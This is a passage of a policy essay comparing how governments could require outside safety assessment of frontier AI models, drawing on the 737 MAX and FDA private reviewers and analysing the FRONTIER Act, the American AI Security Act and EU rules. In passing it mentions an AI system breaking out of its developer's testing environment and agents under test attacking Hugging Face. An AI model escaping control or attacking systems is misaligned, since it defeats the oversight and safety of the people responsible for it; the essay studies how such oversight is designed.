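In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. New flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed each plane's nose down until the pilots lost control. Regulators grounded the model, and American airlines could not fly it for 20 months.

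The US transport department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, reviewed how the FAA had certified the 737 MAX and supervised Boeing's delegates. It concluded that weak guidance and procedures had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). Insurance Journal (2021) reported that FAA officials had not received details of design changes and that the agency lacked the expertise and staff to supervise the delegates properly.

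AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, so rule-breaking alone can't explain the failure. The Columbian reports that the process was badly suited to new systems in an older aircraft model, and the 737 was decades old.

That gap matters for any government that wants to keep the critical checks and delegate the rest, because officials must know which parts are new and dangerous, and they usually learn this from the company. If Larkfield describes a new ability to operate laboratory equipment as a small update, the government may leave checking it to a private assessor, or to Larkfield itself, without realising that the check is critical. The first step of the three-step rule is to decide how critical an audit is, but a government may need to do some of the audit to find out.

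A whistleblower report from the Senate Commerce Committee describes a delegate who had to test engines for the FAA while also preparing them to pass. He said this "would cross a line that should not be crossed". At the time of the report, the FAA was still investigating undue pressure on delegates.

The FAA could also be lenient. Boeing had delivered some 737 MAX aircraft without a working version of a warning required by the approved design. The warning was meant to alert pilots when two sensors gave different readings of the angle between the aircraft's nose and the airflow. According to a letter from House Transportation Committee Democrats, the FAA took no action against the delegates because Boeing had followed its approved quality process when it found the problem.

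In December 2020, Congress passed a reform law that required changes at the FAA and more staff for the office that oversees Boeing, but didn't end delegation. The law also created the ODA Expert Review Panel. FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) says the agency agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone and seven for the FAA alone. In 2021, the inspector general wrote that it was "not clear" that the FAA's oversight could identify future safety problems among Boeing's delegates. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations and promised to carry them out by 2025.

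In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a 737-9 MAX in flight. Boeing had delivered the aircraft two months earlier, according to a production audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General (2024). The failure was in building the aircraft, not in certifying its design, so it doesn't prove that the 2020 law failed, but a regulator has to check both production and design.

The 737 MAX is evidence against leaving assessment to the developer's own staff, since Boeing's delegates weren't independent of Boeing. It is weaker evidence against private assessors in general, though it is sometimes used that way. A separate firm might have been more willing to object, especially if the FAA had chosen it. But the FAA had too few experts of its own, and it would have needed them to supervise an outside firm too.

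### Private reviewers at the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accredited independent private reviewers for lower-risk medical devices. A company that wants to sell such a device usually files a 510(k), a submission arguing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Under a programme that Congress created in 1997, companies with eligible devices can send the submission to an accredited private organisation. The organisation does the main review and makes a recommendation, and the FDA then has 30 days to decide.

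By the three-step rule, this work should suit private firms, because the FDA receives about 4,000 of these submissions a year and the risks are lower and better understood than those of a new kind of device. Yet few companies use the programme. FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* counts 77 submissions through private reviewers in fiscal 2023, 68 in 2024 and 67 in 2025. FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* lists 3,976, 3,657 and 4,151 total 510(k)s for those years, so private reviewers handled less than 2 per cent. Another 43 arrived in the first half of fiscal 2026, a pace that would exceed all three annual totals if it continued.

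A few organisations also do most of the work. FDAnews' *FDA Reports Underused Third Party Review Program for 510(k)s* (2018) reported that only one of seven accredited organisations had completed at least five reviews, almost two decades after the programme began. The latest FDA figures list nine organisations, but two handled 244 of the 255 submissions since October 2022.

Private review doesn't seem to save companies much time. In fiscal 2023, the FDA made its decision an average of 158 days after the private reviewer received the file, compared with 127 days for 510(k)s as a whole. In fiscal 2024, the averages were 149 and 139 days. The comparison is rough, because the FDA calculates the two averages differently and the devices aren't the same, but it suggests one reason so few companies use a private reviewer.

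Private reviewers had recommended clearance for all 233 of these submissions that had reached a final outcome by March 2026. The FDA cleared 203 and refused nine, and most of the other 21 were withdrawn. Recommending clearance every time doesn't prove that the reviewers were lenient, because companies can correct problems before the recommendation goes to the FDA, and some weak applications may never get that far. Still, in nine cases the FDA disagreed with a reviewer it had accredited, on products with relatively modest risks.

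The FDA could make the programme faster by checking less of the reviewers' work. Citeline's *Third-Party Review* describes an FDA plan under which, within three years, almost none of these reviews would need substantial rechecking. The agency would then have more time for riskier devices but would be less likely to catch mistakes like those nine.

Private reviewers have attracted few customers even though they reliably recommend clearance. That may be because the FDA still makes the final decision, so a company gains little by finding a friendly reviewer. Larkfield would have much more reason to look for one if the assessor's approval were enough to release the model.

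## What do current laws and bills choose for the largest AI developers?

Two bills in the US Congress would require outside assessment of the most capable AI models. The FRONTIER Act would rely on private firms hired by the developer, while the American AI Security Act would rely on the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. Neither had become law by the start of December 2026. Existing federal arrangements are voluntary, but the European Union has given its own officials the power to test models.

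### Which developers the FRONTIER Act covers

The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives sorts developers into three groups. Each group has its own duties and those of the groups above it in the table.

| Group | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
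| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework; hire an auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion | Retain a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) |

The revenue and spending figures cover the previous three years and include affiliated companies. A developer needs an IVO only if it meets both thresholds. If Larkfield had spent $12 billion on AI but had only $4 billion in revenue, it would need the yearly audit but no IVO, even if its model were as dangerous as any rival's.

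The June discussion draft had a simpler threshold of more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Hendrix (2026) expected that threshold to cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The IVOs' job also seems to have grown since the draft. Cybersecurity Dive described the draft's IVOs as checking compliance with transparency requirements, whereas under the bill they judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough.

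A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. If training became much cheaper, a company might build a dangerous model for $500 million without needing an auditor or an IVO, and only Congress could extend the rules to cover it.

### The yearly audit

The auditor checks whether Larkfield follows its own framework. Larkfield must give the auditor timely access to the records, staff and systems the auditor reasonably needs. Larkfield can require the auditor to read documents on Larkfield's premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying.

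Neither Larkfield nor its auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must list its staff and disclose any conflicts of interest. It must also assess Larkfield's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for the framework have enough authority.

The report goes to Larkfield first. Within 30 days, Larkfield must publish a summary and a copy of the report. If it redacts anything, it must justify the redactions and send the full version to the Under Secretary.

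Larkfield would face a fine of up to $1 million a day for breaking its own framework. That gives it a reason to promise as little as possible and to keep its promises vague, so that they are hard to break. Federal rules setting minimum requirements for frameworks could limit this, depending on how specific the requirements are.

### What an IVO has to judge

An IVO has the much harder job of judging whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

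A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps someone develop or release a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

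The definition excludes information that people can already find in a similar form from sources other than foundation models. Larkfield therefore couldn't excuse weapons instructions by showing that a rival's model gives the same ones.

Suppose Larkfield's new model would bring $30 billion of benefits, mostly through medical research, but has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected loss is $5 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. It would fail only if the chance of disaster were above 6 per cent. Many people would think even 1 per cent far too high, especially if they gained little from the model.

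The bill doesn't specify how to compare money with lives, or whether a very large disaster should count for more than its expected harm. The Under Secretary could settle some of this in regulations. Otherwise, two honest IVOs could study the same evidence and disagree because one is more cautious. The IVOs would also depend on Larkfield for much of the evidence about benefits, and Larkfield has an incentive to be optimistic.

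Leaving the judgement to a private firm is a weakness because how much danger the public should accept in return for better medicine is a political choice, which a laboratory can't settle by measuring how often a filter fails. Government would have some influence over that choice because the Under Secretary would approve each IVO's methods in advance, but the IVO would apply them to the actual model.

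### Access and reports

Under the bill, IVOs would have stronger rights than the evaluators now working inside AI companies. A very large developer would have to give its IVO unredacted materials and access to staff and systems. The developer could add security and confidentiality rules only if they were narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, and the IVO would have to report any restriction that limited the assessment. OpenAI's current agreement with Apollo Research lets OpenAI withhold material for commercial reasons. Refusing an IVO on those grounds could cost OpenAI up to $1 million a day if the IVO reasonably needed the material.

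The IVO decides how often to report, but must report at least every six months. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so Larkfield couldn't delay a critical report by arguing about its wording after receiving it. However, the bill doesn't stop an IVO from showing its client a draft.

The assessment also covers models that Larkfield uses only internally. If new information undermines an earlier conclusion, the IVO has seven days to say so in a supplementary report.

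State attorneys general can sign up to receive the reports and can sue developers that break the rules. A state could therefore act when the federal government preferred not to, for example because the developer was on good terms with the White House. If the federal government then sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait.

### What happens when the IVO finds a problem?

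Suppose Wexcombe, now a licensed IVO, reports on 1 March that Larkfield's biological safeguards are inadequate and recommends a second filter. Larkfield has until 15 March to say what it will do. Wexcombe then has a week to say whether that would be enough. By 31 March, Larkfield must send the Under Secretary a summary of the findings and Wexcombe's opinion.

Larkfield can keep selling the model throughout March and decline to add the filter. The bill would fine Larkfield for failing to hire an IVO, withholding access or lying about its response, but it sets no penalty for rejecting the IVO's advice. The Under Secretary has to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and those rules might cover cases like this one.

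Fathom (2026), the non-profit that promotes the IVO model, wants to change this part of the bill to give government the power to push companies to close known gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

If Wexcombe thinks catastrophe is imminent, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who can suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The first order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it if the danger continues. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

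These powers are strong, but the bill reserves them for a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. A model with weak safeguards might be dangerous for months without anyone being able to show that a disaster was near. Most of an IVO's critical findings would probably concern dangers like this, and publicity would be the main pressure on Larkfield to fix them.

The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary before issuing an order but doesn't need their agreement. A developer can ask for a hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order. The developer can't go to court until the Secretary issues a final order, except to bring constitutional claims. A Secretary acting on a grudge could therefore keep a model off the market for several weeks before a judge considered the evidence.

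Other parts of the bill limit political interference. The Secretary would have to explain the factual basis for each final order and publish the order, with redactions. No other official, including the President, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An order like the one that cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June would need written reasons if it were based on such a risk.

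### How an IVO can lose its licence

The bill leaves most of the detail on conflicts of interest to regulations, which must require IVOs to disclose their funding and to audit the independence of their own staff and leaders. Applicants have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, even though the developers they assess would hire them. The bill bans result-based pay for the yearly auditor but not for IVOs, so the Under Secretary would have to add that ban.

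The Under Secretary must revoke a licence on any of six findings:

- The IVO's plan is misleading or inaccurate in an important way.
- It departs from the plan so far that its work suffers.
- A change compromises its independence from the industry.
- Models it verified fail to reach the acceptable level of risk mitigation.
- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It has failed to meet its other duties under the bill.

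An IVO can keep its licence after the fourth finding if it reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. Wexcombe therefore has a reason to report the weak filter even if Larkfield might ignore the report, because it could lose its business by keeping quiet. The rule works only if somebody later discovers that the filter was weak, so the government still needs people who can examine models themselves. The bill lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, but the assessor would again be a licensed IVO.

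Another provision would make leniency less risky for a licensed IVO by giving it immunity from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. The only exception is a federal claim for death or serious injury, but not property damage, and victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO caused the harm through wilful misconduct.

In the earlier example, being exposed as lenient would cost Wexcombe $20 million, so a soft report was profitable whenever the chance of exposure was below 21 per cent. If half of that $20 million were damages, immunity would remove them and raise the threshold to 42 per cent.

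Without immunity, good assessors might refuse the work, because a small firm can't insure itself against a $500 billion disaster. But Congress could instead cap an IVO's liability at, say, the amount of insurance it can buy. Wexcombe could then still lose money if it were careless, even if it wasn't deliberately dishonest.

GAO would report yearly on the assessor market, counting the licensed IVOs and recommending ways to keep them independent. When there are only a handful of assessors and clients, a close look at one or two disputed assessments may reveal more than a yearly count.

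### The American AI Security Act

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, announced his bill in September and introduced it with the Republican Mike Lawler on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, it would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before first releasing them and before releasing substantially modified versions. Developers would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and release plans. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes the NSA's access as "full".

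The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The Commerce Department would write the rules, including which models they cover, in coordination with the NSA and the Defense Department. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release.

For a dangerous model, this is much stronger than an IVO report. If the NSA told Larkfield to add a second filter, Larkfield would normally have to do so before selling the model.

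The range of risks is narrower, though. A release review doesn't examine a model that Larkfield uses only for its own research, and the listed subjects don't include whether the model escapes control or whether staff follow safety procedures. OpenAI was testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July when the attack happened, so a review just before release could have come too late. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, although an IVO that reports twice a year might also have missed those agents.

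Each NSA review could take 30 days, and the NSA could extend it once by another 30. If six developers each made eight major releases a year, the NSA would have about four reviews under way on average, or eight if it always used the extension. Each developer would have a release ready about every 46 days, so with 60-day reviews it would often submit its next model before the NSA finished reviewing the previous one.

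If the government doesn't finish in time, the developer can release the model anyway. This protects companies from queues like the one FedRAMP once had, but it also means an administration could weaken the law by understaffing the NSA, without asking Congress to repeal anything. Experts consulted by Stein and colleagues estimated that fully testing every major release could take hundreds of people. The NSA would need fewer because it covers fewer risks, but it would need them from the first day.

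The public should at least know when the NSA misses a review deadline. Congress could require the agency to disclose this, so that customers don't assume a released model has passed. The review period should start only when the agency has working access to the model, or a developer could use up half the period by sending the wrong version.

The two bills might conflict if Congress passed both. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders would be the only federal means of restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to that section. Larkfield could therefore argue that the NSA's conditions were unenforceable. The NSA could reply that a dangerous ability is not yet an imminent risk, and a court would have to decide. Congress could avoid the dispute by including an express reference to that section in Gottheimer's bill.

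### Arguments over the two bills

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors say it covers very few companies and gives them one national standard. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes all six sponsors. Scott Franklin, a Republican, says the spending thresholds spare smaller companies unnecessary red tape. Scott Peters, a Democrat, says advice from researchers and campaigners improved the June draft. OpenAI's Chris Lehane has similarly asked for federal rules aimed at a few well-resourced laboratories.

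Another sponsor, the Republican Erin Houchin, pointed to an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment, and said such incidents shouldn't stay "behind closed doors". That is a good argument for the incident reports the bill requires, but it doesn't show who should do the assessments. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, was more cautious, calling the bill imperfect and only a first step, but he wanted something this Congress could pass.

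Supporters of IVOs also say they are better than the likely alternative. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action says not relying on them would be riskier. This is convincing if the alternative is no compulsory assessment, the current federal position. It is less convincing as an answer to Gottheimer, who proposes a different assessor.

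J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Washington Examiner that the June draft would be "just words on paper" without federal workers to enforce it. The same criticism applies to the later bill, which includes no money for licensing IVOs. It would charge large developers a registration fee, but only enough to run the register. Raising that fee to pay for experts to supervise IVOs would be a simple improvement.

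Gottheimer presents his bill as a way to make AI deployment safe without stopping it. His case for government testers doesn't justify choosing the NSA in particular. The NSA has deep expertise in cyberattacks, but most of the government's expertise in pathogens is in other agencies, so the NSA would need help with biological tests.

Other legislators have proposed different public bodies. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would make developers submit their models to the Energy Department for testing. That department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it also has secure buildings and staff with security clearances. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) describes a third bill, which would establish a federal centre to research and evaluate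 AI. The House Science Committee advanced that bill on 25 June. Unless Congress chooses one agency to lead, several might compete for the same specialists and ask developers for the same tests.

Much of the opposition to the FRONTIER Act concerns state laws. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, opposed the June draft because it would limit what states could do. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected similarly, saying that states had protected people while Congress stalled.

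The draft's limits on state laws would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. The limits in the bill introduced in July cover fewer subjects but have no expiry date. Lori Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". States could lose working rules in return for an IVO scheme that might not produce a report for years.

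### Prospects in the new Congress

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on 23 July, and was still pending in Energy and Commerce in September. Gottheimer's bill went to Energy and Commerce and the Intelligence Committee. Both bills will have to be reintroduced if they don't pass before the new Congress begins in January.

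The Democrats will then hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so they would need at least four Republicans there. Overriding a presidential veto would take 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, if every Democrat voted to override and nobody was absent.

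Given those numbers, Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act is risky. Her changes on state laws and self-improving AI address some criticisms, but Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had not agreed to them by the start of December. A stronger bill may pass the House more easily but still fail in the Senate or at the White House.

The Democrats also disagree among themselves. Gottheimer is a founding co-chair of a House commission on AI. Hendrix reported that the commission's co-chairs said the June draft couldn't "serve as the basis for productive dialogue". The sponsors have since split up the draft, which may have resolved some of the co-chairs' objections.

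The Democrat Sam Liccardo told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates both already support disclosure and third-party auditing, so the yearly audit is probably the easiest part to pass. Compulsory government testing also has supporters. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the release of catastrophically risky models.

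Congress could combine the bills by giving the NSA the weapons and cyber tests and leaving the broader assessment of a company to an IVO. The IVO could share its findings on safeguards with the NSA, and the NSA could give the IVO an unclassified summary of its test results. Larkfield would deal with two assessors, but they would mostly examine different things.

### What the United States has adopted

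President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 is much less demanding than either bill. According to MeriTalk, the order's framework for giving the government early access to models is voluntary, and the order explicitly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing, approval before release, or permits for new models. If government testers found that Larkfield's model could help make a weapon, this framework wouldn't let them block its release.

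On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence". According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor who reports to a company's board can help honest directors learn what their staff are doing. But because the accord is voluntary, a signatory could break its promise by rejecting its auditor's advice and still be acting legally.

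In 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, which requires frontier developers to get third-party audits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* places the law's passage shortly before the federal draft in June. California and New York don't require such audits, so the Illinois law could become the first American test of compulsory private audits for frontier AI, unless Congress overrides it first.

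### The European design

The European Union's AI Act allows both public officials and private experts to evaluate AI models. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model through its AI Office or appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. It can use this power when a developer's documents don't show whether the developer is obeying the law, or to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models.

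Larkfield would have to give them access to the model, and the Commission can ask for the source code. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. If necessary, it can restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

Developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model. For routine checks, the Commission relies mostly on developers and the outsiders they hire. A voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, calls for qualified independent evaluators in addition to developers' own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one that has already met the Code's requirements, or if it searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified.

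That second exception deals with a shortage of assessors more simply than the FRONTIER Act does. When nobody qualified is available, Larkfield can release its model without an outside test, as long as it allows for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. But a developer might be able to use the exception because it set terms that few evaluators would accept.

The Commission's own powers partly make up for this. If it doubts Larkfield's account, it can send officials or choose the experts itself, and Larkfield can't replace them. Companies report on themselves and officials check some of the reports, as with tax returns. This takes fewer public staff than reviewing every release, but officials might not examine a dangerous model until people are already using it.

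### Who does what under each scheme

The table leaves out Illinois and the White House accord. Where a scheme's funding isn't explicit, it shows who would normally pay.

| Scheme | Who writes the standard? | Who chooses the assessor? | Who pays? | Who tests? | Who judges? | Who can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act: yearly audit | The developer, within federal minimum rules | The developer | The developer | A private auditor checks compliance | The auditor | The Commerce Secretary, only for imminent catastrophic risk |
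| FRONTIER Act: IVO | Congress and the Under Secretary; the IVO proposes its methods | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The developer | The IVO or its subcontractors | The IVO | The Commerce Secretary, only for imminent catastrophic risk |
| American AI Security Act | The Commerce Department, with the NSA and Defense Department | Congress names the NSA | The government | The NSA | The NSA | The NSA, through its recommendations, if it meets the deadline |
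| June 2026 executive order | Federal agencies | The government, if the developer takes part | The government | Government testers | Government testers | Nobody under the order |
| EU AI Act: Commission evaluation | EU law and the Commission | The Commission | The Commission | The AI Office or appointed experts | The Commission | The Commission |
| EU Code of Practice | The Code and the developer's own framework | The developer | The developer | The developer and outside evaluators | The developer, with the AI Office supervising | The Commission, using its powers under the Act |
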